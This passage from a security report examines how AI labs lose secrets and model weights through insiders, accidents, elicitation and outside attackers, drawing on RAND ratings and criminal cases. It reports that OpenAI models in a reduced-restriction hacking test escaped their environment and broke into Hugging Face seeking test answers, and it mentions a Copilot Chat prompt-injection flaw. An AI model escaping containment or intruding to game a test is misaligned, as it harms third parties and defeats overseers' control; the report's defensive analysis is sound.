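Several of the cases occurred close to an actual or possible job change. Li had accepted an offer from a rival, the employee in OpenAI's lawsuit went back to Apple, and Alfozan was discussing work in Saudi Arabia. Ding's case is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern. He made his first upload more than 19 months before he planned to resign and his last one eight months before. If Google had reviewed only the final 90 days of uploads from its network, it would have found none of the uploads prosecutors described.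 It would also have missed the December download, which went from his personal cloud account to his own computer.

The pattern also partly reflects when companies look, since reviews after a resignation can't catch people who copy files and stay.

Everyone in the table came under suspicion, so these cases are a poor guide to insiders who were never suspected. Ding promoted his company with a document that named Google's platform, and whoever bugged OpenAI's conference room left the recorder where staff could find it. A researcher who memorises a training method and explains it to a new employer would leave far less evidence.

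None of the six cases includes a proven theft on behalf of a government. That doesn't mean such thefts are rare. Even if these cases were a random sample, which they certainly aren't, a type of theft that made up 39% of the total would be missing from six cases about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.39)^6 ≈ 0.05

Early official statements are not a reliable guide to state involvement either. Ding's espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, senior officials spoke of foreign threats and national security, but about five weeks later prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage. They could still find some, so any state link in Alfozan's case is unresolved for now.

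## How do secrets leak through careless, manipulated and departing staff?

An AI developer can lose secrets even when none of its staff wants to harm it. An employee who publishes a file by mistake is a negligent insider, and one whom a stranger tricks into talking is an unwitting insider. A researcher who changes jobs and uses what she remembers is harder to classify, because she may not realise her old employer considers it secret. Journalists have documented several accidents at AI companies, but most of the evidence on leaks through conversation and memory is expert opinion.

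### Accidents at Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic had two accidental leaks within a week in March 2026. On 26 March, Fortune told the company that anyone could search nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog. Anthropic closed public access and blamed "human error" in configuring its web publishing software, according to Fortune (2026). The files included a draft post about the unreleased model Claude Mythos and, as Nolan (2026) reported, details of an exclusive CEO event. Anthropic announced the model about two weeks later, so rivals gained little time from the leak.

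Days after the first leak, Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its popular coding tool. An update the company released on npm, a site where developers share software, included a 59.8-megabyte file meant only for internal debugging. The file was a source map, which links the code that runs on a user's computer to the readable code the engineers wrote. TechSpot reports that the file let anyone reconstruct roughly 512,000 lines of source code, and that copies appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours.

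The leak exposed Claude Code's "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and limits what it does. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among algorithmic insights, so by their definition Anthropic leaked research know-how as well as product code. The leak did not expose model weights, customer data or credentials, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026).

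Roy Paz, a security researcher, thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, its normal process let the file through, which is arguably worse. The leak was the second such mistake in just over a year, after an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in February 2025.

According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a technical staff member at Elon Musk's company xAI left a private key in a GitHub repository, where for two months anyone could have used it to query xAI's private models. Some of those models appeared to be custom-made for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and X. In July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, accidentally published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models, KrebsOnSecurity reported. A July article by KrebsOnSecurity (2025)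 describes the earlier leaker as a DOGE employee too, which conflicts with the site's original account, so it is unclear whom that person worked for. Either way, Elez's case suggests that a developer also depends on the care of people it doesn't employ.

A company can quickly cancel a leaked key, but it can't recall source code that strangers have copied. But keys leak often. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 GitHub commits (saved changes to code) contain an unprotected secret.

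Employees can also give material to an outside company without making it public, for example by pasting code into that company's chatbot to find a bug. These leaks are harder to assess than Anthropic's because no copies appear online, and the harm depends on what the company stores and who can read it.

### How RAND consulted its experts

RAND's study of algorithmic insights, published on 20 July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to list the ways research know-how can leak. Twenty experts took part in its May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, ten in person and ten by completing worksheets in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real attacks.

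The result was a list of 44 attack routes in nine categories. RAND had already identified 38 of them in its earlier work on model weights. The other six apply specifically to insights:

- former employees
- elicitation, in which someone draws out information in conversation without revealing why they want it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside a building
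- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

Five of these six involve what people know, say or display. The earlier study had less reason to include them because nobody can leak a weight file by reciting it in conversation.

Experts judged whether each route was feasible for attackers at each of RAND's five levels of operational capacity. They answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). With a simple linear conversion, a route that 15 of 20 experts considered feasible would score:

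1 + 4 × (15 ÷ 20) = 4

A score like this measures how many experts thought the attack was feasible, not how easy they thought it was. If all 20 experts thought an attack was barely feasible, it would score 5. The researchers also compared the attackers' scores with those of the proposed defences, and used the gaps to adjust their recommended security levels.

The experts were most concerned about human intelligence. They worried about bribery and blackmail, but also about employees who let something slip in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Technical controls can't do much to prevent these slips, since the employee isn't using any system the company can monitor.

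### What the ratings can't show

An easy attack can still be rare, perhaps because few people want to carry it out. The study doesn't estimate how many insights leak by each route, so it can't show that conversations cause more losses than hacking.

The choice of experts probably also affected the results. Most participants worked in security, and three specialised in human intelligence attacks. Only one had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety. Professional background influenced opinions about defences. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while most from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. A panel with more AI researchers might have reached a different view of what staff can give away in a casual conversation.

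A full set of ratings also requires 220 judgements, one for each of 44 routes at each of five levels, and few people have specialist knowledge of all the routes. Readers can't easily check how strongly the experts agreed, because the appendix the report cites for the full scores is instead about how to divide up sensitive information.

The finding about people is still plausible, partly because some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on opinion. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, testers tried to read sensitive information from screens and workspaces. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and that 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. Testers might succeed less often at an AI lab, because a training method may be much harder to recognise than the sensitive information at an ordinary company.

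### Elicitation at conferences and social events

Elicitation works because the employee thinks she is having a normal conversation. The other person asks questions that sound like professional interest, and she answers as she would any colleague. Elicitation can happen at a poster session, at a conference dinner or in an online technical forum.

Suppose a researcher at a leading lab meets a man at a conference who asks whether a newly published training method works on very large models. She replies that her team tried it for three months and gave up. He now knows that her lab considers the method a dead end, even though she showed him no code and described no secret technique. If he works for a rival, he can save his team three months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treated knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight's value, and noted that some insights are simple enough to share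 in a 30-minute call.

AI researchers are unusually exposed to this because their field values open discussion, and they may not know which details their employer wants to keep secret. Social events also lower people's guard. The man at the conference might be a spy, a competitor's employee, a student or an honest researcher who is curious, and the researcher could leak the same information to any of them. If he is only curious and later repeats what she said to a friend at a rival lab, nobody has manipulated her, so she is negligent at most.

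Elicitation is very hard to count because the victim often doesn't know that anything has happened, and a company that sees a rival drop a research project can't tell whether someone talked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no documented case of elicitation at an AI company. This is only weak evidence that elicitation is rare, because a successful attempt leaves little for an investigator to find.

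Social engineering, tricking someone into an action that helps an attack, is closely related. The attacker often wants a login code or access to a system rather than the secret itself. Inventing a reason for asking is easier in AI research because the systems are complicated and many technical requests sound plausible. Remote work makes it harder for employees to check in person whether a colleague really sent a message.

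### Knowledge that leaves with former staff

People who change jobs usually know that any files they copy before leaving belong to the company, but they may think of their knowledge of how their old team solved a problem as experience.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give only one example of the risk from former employees, a 2025 indictment that matches Linwei Ding's case. Ding deliberately copied files while still working at Google, so his case doesn't show how often people unknowingly pass on secrets from memory. The main argument for that risk is that researchers move between labs with similar problems, and new colleagues naturally ask them what they have tried before.

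It isn't always clear which questions about their old employer's work departing staff are allowed to answer. US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A researcher who has learned to recognise when a training run is about to fail can use that skill anywhere. Her old lab's exact recipe for mixing training data is probably a trade secret, even if she remembers all of it. A general sense of which kinds of data helped most falls between the two, and she and her old employer could disagree in good faith about who is entitled to it.

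RAND recommends confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic insights, and exit procedures that remind people of their continuing duties. A general reminder won't help someone who doesn't know which of her ideas are secret. A detailed list would be clearer, but the company would be giving a departing employee a single document containing its most valuable methods.

The risk from departed staff usually falls with time, because algorithms improve so quickly that a researcher who left a year ago may remember methods her old lab has already replaced. But some insights stay valuable for much longer, including ideas that many later methods build on.

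### Why even weak attackers can use these routes

The experts judged four routes feasible even for the amateurs at OC1, the lowest of RAND's levels: former employees, social engineering, exposed credentials and badly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these routes work mainly because of human mistakes and weak company procedures, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

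A former employee's knowledge is already outside the company's control, so someone who wants it doesn't have to break into anything. Social engineering can take little more than a convincing message, and an attacker who fails with one employee can try another.

These ratings cover obtaining an insight but not profiting from it. A better-equipped attacker is therefore still more dangerous than an amateur, even when both could start the same conversation.

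### When an internal assistant knows too much

Many developers give their engineers AI assistants that can search or edit the company's code. An assistant that can read everything is more useful, but it can also reveal material to staff who don't have permission to open it.

Suppose only ten people can open the repository containing a new training method, but the company's coding assistant can read every repository. An engineer outside the group asks the assistant why her model trains slowly. The assistant finds the restricted code and suggests a version of the method. The repository's controls worked as designed, but they checked the assistant's permissions rather than hers. She may never learn that the suggestion came from restricted work, so she could easily describe it to someone else.

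If the assistant looks up files to answer a question, the company can limit each search to files the user is allowed to read. This doesn't work if the company trained the assistant on the restricted code, because what it learned is part of the model. RAND therefore recommends that developers review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary as the insights.

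Security staff at leading AI companies told RAND that they were increasingly worried about this, but the documented examples are deliberate attacks. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant that let an attacker extract code and keys from other people's private repositories by hiding instructions in text the assistant read. The flaw shows how an assistant's broad access can bypass ordinary permissions, but it isn't evidence of how often assistants show colleagues restricted material by accident.

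### The case for open discussion

Labs could reduce all these leaks by telling fewer people about each insight, and RAND centres its advice on this compartmentalisation. Employees can't reveal projects they don't know about, whether they are careless, deceived or working for a new employer.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate need-to-know rules with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data. In a lab with no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under basic need-to-know rules, her manager asks the team working on the recipe, which sends a summary. At the highest security level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary in a secure facility, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to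 her team on a storage device.

The restrictions make the recipe much harder to steal, but they also make Dr. Chen's work slower and harder to check. With only a summary, she can't compare it with the recipe. If the summary's writers have overlooked an interaction between the recipe and one kind of data, she may waste a large training run before anyone notices.

Openness between companies has benefits too. The important insights that RAND's report gives as examples come mostly from published research, including the transformer and the scaling laws that help labs plan training runs. Defenders also learn from published work, such as the research Anthropic chose to publish, which RAND cites to show that someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model. Each lab may still prefer to read its rivals' work and keep its own secret, even though every lab would lose if they all did so.

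RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong protection was costly and that states were a serious threat. They disagreed about whether the extra security was worth the lost productivity, and RAND leaves that decision to each developer. Only one expert in AI research took part, so the researchers who would lose the most productivity had little say.

Basic need-to-know rules seem worthwhile for a lab's most valuable unpublished methods, since a summary is often enough for other staff and takes little effort to write. Applying the strictest rules to all research would be much harder to justify, especially for ideas that other labs will probably discover within weeks. A lab could restrict a few methods and leave the rest open to discussion, but it would have to choose them early, often before anyone knows which ones will matter.

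## Is an insider or an outside attacker more likely to steal model weights?

The most likely thief of model weights seems to be an outside group that uses an employee's access, often without the employee knowing. This conclusion has to rest on expert judgement, other kinds of break-ins and the number of people at a lab who can reach the weights, because there are no confirmed thefts of weights to count. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found none publicly documented as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

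### What the empty record is worth

AI companies suffer serious break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their usual restrictions reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, but the incident is not a confirmed theft of a developer's secret weights.

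How much the lack of confirmed thefts tells us depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose that thieves have secretly copied a leading model three times, and that each theft had a one in ten chance of coming out. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is:

0.9^3 ≈ 73%

If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, the figure would be about 13%. For thefts by states, the lower chance of discovery is probably more accurate. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study of model weights said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most capable intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone finds them.

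No theft by either an insider or an outsider has been confirmed, so the record doesn't help much in judging which is more likely. It is better evidence against thefts where the thief publishes the weights, because other people would soon recognise a leading model.

Two older leaks sometimes appear in lists of stolen models. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of an early customer. Of these, RAND counted one known leak, "and arguably two", of a model among the most capable of its time.

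In these leaks, the developers had already given the weights to people outside the company, so nobody had to defeat the developers' own security. The leaks show that people with permission to hold a model can leak it, but they are a poor guide to how someone would steal weights that a lab keeps on its own servers.

### How RAND's experts rated the routes

RAND's study is the main source on how someone might steal weights. It groups 38 attack routes into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, obtaining credentials, entering buildings, attacking suppliers and human intelligence. RAND asked its experts how feasible each route was for attackers at five levels of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5).

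In the 2024 study, each score from 1 to 5 is a rough chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The scores in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights instead reflected how many experts thought an attack feasible.

The table compares the three main ways of using a disloyal or threatened insider with four common ways of attacking from a distance.

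| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and other cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using a known software flaw the victim hasn't fixed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a new software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

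According to RAND's experts, these remote attacks are at least as feasible as bribery at every level. Amateurs and lone professionals have little chance of successfully bribing or threatening an employee, but they can sometimes find an exposed password. Bribery and extortion become realistic at OC3, the level of crime syndicates. Placing an agent requires a state, and only the most capable states are very likely to succeed.

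These scores don't measure the odds of losing a model, because RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. RAND also asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security. Leading labs should be harder to attack, since RAND wrote in 2026 that most of them might already follow practices close to its lower security levels.

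A bigger problem for this comparison is that RAND didn't separately score employees who decide on their own to steal the weights. Its human intelligence scores cover bribery, extortion and placement, which all begin with an outsider. Most insiders who have been caught started on their own, so the scores leave out what is probably the most common kind of malicious insider. RAND recognised that insiders could use routes from many of the nine categories, and its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

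The experts' answers also varied widely on human intelligence, much more than on software attacks. Most of them commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND set each score by judging where opinion centred rather than by calculating an average. The difference between a 4 for bribery and a 5 for social engineering is therefore too small to show whether an insider or an outsider is more likely to steal weights. The gap between the scores for amateurs and syndicates is much more convincing.

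### Which security level should stop an insider?

RAND designed its third security level, SL3, to stop crime syndicates and insiders, including senior researchers with wide access. At this level, people use the weights through software that makes copying them difficult. The company runs an insider threat programme, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and has an outside team test how far an insider could get. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that defeating one isn't enough to steal the weights.

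RAND generally assigned defences to the lowest security level (SL) at which attackers had more than a minimal chance of success. By that rule, protection against bribery and extortion belongs at SL3 and protection against placed agents at SL4, which RAND designed to withstand ordinary state operations. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and raises the number of independent layers of defence to four.

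An employee working for a foreign intelligence service could therefore steal weights from a lab that is well protected against employees acting alone. At SL5, the highest security level, anyone entering the rooms that hold the weights must be supervised. RAND said in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist.

Its experts disagreed about how much of this was necessary. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. If the second group is right, the comparison between insiders and outsiders matters less for the most capable states, because they could succeed with or without an insider.

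### What has changed since 2024

Outside attackers now have more help from AI. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's models combined stolen credentials with flaws still unknown to the software's makers. RAND had rated finding such a flaw as nearly out of reach for an amateur and unlikely for a lone professional. This was not among the seven attack routes, out of 38, that RAND marked as likely to change quickly.

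If ordinary criminals get similar tools, RAND's lower scores for outsiders will be too low. The Hugging Face attack doesn't prove that criminals already have such tools, because the models involved included one that OpenAI hadn't released, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix their own flaws first. Still, the tools probably help outsiders more than insiders, who often don't need to break in.

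Insiders could also use AI to steal weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee could take over an AI model inside the company and use it to send the model's weights to a foreign government. The employee might not need direct access to the weights if the model, or the systems it controls, had enough access. The case is hypothetical, but it means a lab can't estimate its insider risk just by listing the people with permission to open the weight files.

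Some outsiders may also have less reason to steal weights than they did, because they can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on that model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND had listed distillation among its 38 routes but scored it only 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5.

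A company that can use distillation to copy much of what a model does through its public interface may decide that bribing an engineer isn't worth the trouble. But distillation only produces an imitation, and outsiders can't use it on a model the public can't access. An attacker who wants an unreleased model or a version without safety filters therefore still has good reason to steal the weights.

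Protection still lags behind the strongest attackers. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, describes defending against them as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes special hardware to guard the weights, which could make theft harder for both insiders and outsiders.

### The case for insiders

An insider's greatest advantage is access, but some employees have much more access to the weights than others. If the lab makes everyone use a restricted interface, a researcher who wants to steal the weights must bypass it or persuade an administrator to help. She knows more than an outsider but may face many of the same technical barriers. The few employees who maintain the storage and servers, or who can change the access rules, have a much larger advantage.

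Knowledge of the company's defences also helps. An employee may know which alarms produce so many false alerts that nobody checks them, or that a team keeps an extra copy of a model on a less secure system. RAND rated finding extra copies of sensitive data 3 for OC3 and 5 for both levels above it. An outsider who doesn't know about the less secure copy could waste weeks trying to steal the best-protected one. In a large lab, though, few employees know the whole security system, and an intruder who can read the company's internal messages for a year might learn more about it than a typical researcher knows.

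Physical presence is the insider advantage that people most easily overrate. The recorder at OpenAI shows what someone with a badge can allegedly do in an office, but weights are usually in a data centre, possibly hundreds of miles away, where a researcher's badge may not open the door. Physical access matters most for data centre technicians. They may work for a contractor, and a lab could easily forget them when it lists its insiders.

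An insider also has to be willing to steal the weights, and most people aren't. She risks her career and her freedom, and the logs may contain her name. If her first attempt sets off an alarm, she is unlikely to get another. She may be able to get most of what she wants by taking documents instead of weights, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

### The case for outsiders

Outsiders can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has only a 1% chance of success and that attackers make 100 attempts in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

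1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, because the same defence can stop many of them. If every attacker relies on weak employee passwords and the lab replaces passwords with physical keys, the hundredth attempt is no more likely to work than the first. The calculation is more realistic when attackers change their methods after each failure. States can do this fairly cheaply because they build tools once and reuse them on many targets. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 across all their targets.

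Outsiders also usually face less risk of arrest. A government hacker working from her own country may never be tried in an American court, whereas the FBI can easily arrest an employee in San Francisco. The difference is smaller for criminal hackers, who may live in countries that cooperate with American police, and for insiders who plan to leave the country as soon as they have copied the weights.

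An outsider also has the advantage of not needing to find an employee willing to betray the company. Approaching the wrong person could expose the operation, since that person might report it to the security team. A software attack avoids this risk, though a clumsy one may still set off an alarm.

Data on breaches in general also suggests that outsiders are the more likely thieves. In Verizon's latest data, 12% of breaches involved insiders and about 3% involved deliberate misuse. These figures are a weak guide to weight theft, because many outside attackers look for any poorly defended company whose data they can sell or hold to ransom, and a lab's best-protected files are much harder to steal than a shop's customer list.

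Outsiders also have to move the weights out after finding them. A lab can slow this down by limiting how much data may leave the servers. If a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole file takes 200 days:

2,000 ÷ 10 = 200

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limits on network traffic. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. These limits also slow down an insider who copies the files remotely, but they don't stop someone who can walk out with a storage drive. That is one reason RAND wants supervised access at its highest level.

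### When the outsider needs an insider for one step

Many attacks don't fit neatly into either category. RAND gives the example of the breach at LastPass, a password manager. An outside group planned the theft, but it got in through a careless employee's personal computer. The attackers used a flaw in media software that the employee hadn't updated, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

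Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies, began with targeted phishing messages. Anyone who fell for one was an unwitting insider, but most people would call the operation an outside attack. Social engineering, the route RAND's experts rated highest overall, depends on insiders in the same way.

Knowing help from one employee can also improve an outsider's chances without making the theft an inside job. Suppose a group needs to complete four steps, and each has a 70% chance of success. Its chance of completing all four is:

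0.7^4 ≈ 24%

Now suppose an administrator could take care of two of the steps, and the group has a 70% chance of bribing him. It then needs only the bribe and the two remaining steps to work:

0.7^3 ≈ 34%

The bribe helps less than one might expect because the attempt to persuade him can fail. If he had offered his help unasked, the chance of success would rise to 49%. A technically skilled group might reasonably avoid the risk of approaching him, while a group that is good at persuasion but poor at hacking would gain much more from trying. Some criminal groups already advertise for employees who will sell access to their employers' systems.

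The answer depends on whether we classify thefts by who started them or by whether they relied on an insider's access. Outsiders probably start most attempts to steal weights, since there are so many of them and they risk less. Most attempts that get far probably involve an insider's access, including access gained by stealing an account or tricking an employee. A malicious insider acting alone is probably the least common kind of thief, but could be very hard to stop if they are one of the few people who run the weight servers.

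Many defences work against both groups. RAND points out that protection against insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. For example, requiring two people to approve every export of a model guards against both a dishonest engineer and an outsider using her account.

### How the number of people with access changes the risk

A lab can do more about the number of people who can copy its weights than about their private intentions. Let *p* be the chance that any one of them tries to steal the weights in a given year, and let *N* be the number of people. The chance that a particular person doesn't try is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody tries is that figure multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one attempt is:

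1 − (1 − p)^N

Take an invented value for *p* of 1 in 10,000. With 50 people, the chance of an attempt in a year is:

1 − 0.9999^50 ≈ 0.5%

With 500 people it is:

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 4.9%

With ten times as many people, the risk is nearly ten times as high. If nothing else changed, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years would be about 4.9% with 50 people and 39% with 500.

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for AI staff, and the answer depends on it as much as on the headcount:

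| People with access | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

These are yearly chances of an attempt, not of a successful theft. If half of all attempts succeed, the middle figure for 500 people falls to about 2.5%. Insiders acting on their own would be the larger threat only if outsiders had less than about a 2.5% chance of stealing the weights in a year. The outsiders' chance could easily be higher than that at a lab with weak network security, and might be lower at one that has kept its weights off the internet.

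The formula holds only if people decide independently, and often they don't. A round of dismissals could anger a whole team at once, or one thief could recruit friends. If each person's average risk stays the same, such clustering lowers the chance that anyone tries in a given year, because the attempts are concentrated in fewer years. It also makes those years more dangerous. For example, three colleagues working together could defeat a rule that requires two people to approve each transfer.

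The formula also assumes that everyone has the same *p* and that *p* doesn't change with *N*. Suppose a lab cuts access from 500 people to 50, and a foreign intelligence service finds out who the 50 are. If its attention makes each of them ten times as likely to steal, the chance of an attempt is still about 4.9%, as it was before the cut. However, a lab can watch and protect 50 people much more closely than 500.

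Restricted interfaces reduce the disagreement among RAND's experts over how far to cut access, because they let employees use a model without being able to copy its weights. A lab might let 2,000 employees run experiments while only 40 can reach the files. *N* should include only people who could copy the weights, but that includes contractors, cloud staff and anyone who can give themselves permission.

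### What labs promise to defend against

Bengio and colleagues report that some developers publicly commit to stopping insiders from stealing weights, while others make no public commitment. A developer that makes no commitment may still have good defences, but people outside the company have no standard by which to judge them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required stricter protection once a model reached certain levels of capability. Models that might, for instance, help someone make dangerous weapons needed a level of protection called ASL-3. An early version of ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, along with all insiders working for or under pressure from a state.

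The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because it referred more to access than to skill. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to control "basic" insider risk, which it defined as the risk from employees with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore did not cover the people best placed to steal the weights, even though the policy listed internal employees among the threats it covered.

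ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are easy to confuse, but they treat insiders differently. SL3 covers a senior researcher with significant access who decides to steal, whereas ASL-3, after the change, did not cover an engineer with routine access to the weight servers.

Anthropic called the change minor, but the timing was awkward because the company introduced ASL-3 protections the same month, with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic may have chosen to admit a limit rather than promise something it couldn't do, or it may have lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. Both may be true, and either way customers and regulators learned of a gap that a vaguer policy would have hidden.

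The 2025 wording is no longer Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, is built around a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports. The February 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the security standard. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since kept, narrowed or dropped this exclusion or the older one for state-backed insiders.

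A lab's promise to protect its weights from "insiders" means little until the lab explains which ones. Defences that stop a curious recruiter may not stop a server administrator, and defences that stop an administrator acting alone may fail if a state is helping him. A promise to stop "non-state attackers" is also unclear, because it may or may not cover an employee paid by a foreign government. Labs could settle most of this without revealing their defences by publishing whether their standard covers people who can copy the weights, and whether it still covers them when a state backs them.

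## How do ransomware and extortion groups recruit employees?

Ransomware groups break into organisations, lock their files and demand money to unlock them. Many also copy data and threaten to publish it, and some extortion groups do only this. Most attacks come entirely from outside, but some groups pay employees to let them in. They find these employees through personal contacts, unsolicited messages and public advertisements. Most of what is known about the offers comes from people who refused them, so the amounts employees accept are less certain than the amounts criminals offer.

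### What an employee can sell

An employee can give a ransomware or extortion group a working login immediately. Without inside help, the group has to steal a password, buy one from another criminal, trick a member of staff or find a flaw in the company's software. An employee can also help the group pass the second login check that many companies add, such as a prompt on the employee's phone. A US government review of the extortion group LAPSUS$ found that insiders gave it credentials, approved these prompts or used their own access on its behalf, according to BleepingComputer.

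The best person to bribe depends on what the group wants. NCC Group, a security company, reports that ransomware groups often target IT and technical staff because a single staff account can give access to many systems. A group that only wants customer records can approach someone in customer support instead.

Criminals pay either a fixed fee or a share of the ransom. A share costs them nothing if the victim refuses to pay. Suppose that one attack in five earns a $4 million ransom. Paying every insider $200,000 in advance costs the group $200,000 per attack. Promising a quarter of the ransom costs the same on average:

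0.2 × 0.25 × $4,000,000 = $200,000

A group that offers a share of the proceeds pays only after it has made money, so the employee risks getting nothing. A fixed fee makes more sense for a small, well-defined item that the buyer can check on delivery, such as a batch of customer records.

The employee also has to trust criminals to pay, and can't sue them if they don't. Some groups try to solve this with a deposit or an escrow account, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done.

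### The offer to a Tesla employee

The most detailed public account of an approach to an employee is an FBI agent's sworn statement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020). In July 2020, Kriuchkov, a Russian in his twenties, messaged a man he had met in 2016. The man worked for a company in Nevada, which the court papers don't name but SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* identifies as Tesla. His job there isn't stated, but Fortune (2020) describes him as a Russian immigrant with no criminal record.

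Kriuchkov flew to the United States, took the employee and two of his associates on trips to Lake Tahoe and elsewhere, and paid for nearly everything. In Burkett's account, spy recruitment also starts with small favours. Kriuchkov waited several days before explaining that he worked for a group that paid employees to install malicious software. The group would steal Tesla's data and threaten to publish it, and the employee would get $500,000.

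The employee told Tesla's security office, which called the FBI. At a later meeting, which the FBI recorded, he asked for $1 million, and the group eventually agreed. The higher figure isn't good evidence of what a willing insider would charge, because he was already working with the FBI and didn't intend to install anything. The original $500,000 is a better guide to what the group expected to pay.

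Kriuchkov said the group hoped to get $4 million from Tesla. His figures imply roughly this division:

| Recipient | Amount | Share of the ransom |
|---|---|---|
| The group's leader | $2 million | 50% |
| The employee | $1 million | 25% |
| Kriuchkov | $250,000 | 6% |
| Cost of the malicious software | $250,000 | 6% |
| Not accounted for | $500,000 | 13% |

The employee's fixed fee was about a quarter of the expected ransom. It included a $500,000 increase, half of which came out of Kriuchkov's own fee, cutting it from $500,000 to $250,000. The group said it never paid in advance, but it later agreed to send about $10,000 in bitcoin, then postponed the payment because it was busy with another victim.

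The FBI arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles on 22 August 2020, before anyone had installed the software. He pleaded guilty in March 2021. Butler Eagle (2021) reports that a judge sentenced him to 10 months in custody, most or all of which he had already served, and ordered him to pay about $14,825 in restitution.

Kriuchkov also claimed that the group had used insiders at several other companies, one of whom still worked for his employer three and a half years later. He had an obvious reason to reassure the employee, who was afraid of getting caught. The FBI's statement records the claim but does not confirm it.

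### A message to a BBC reporter

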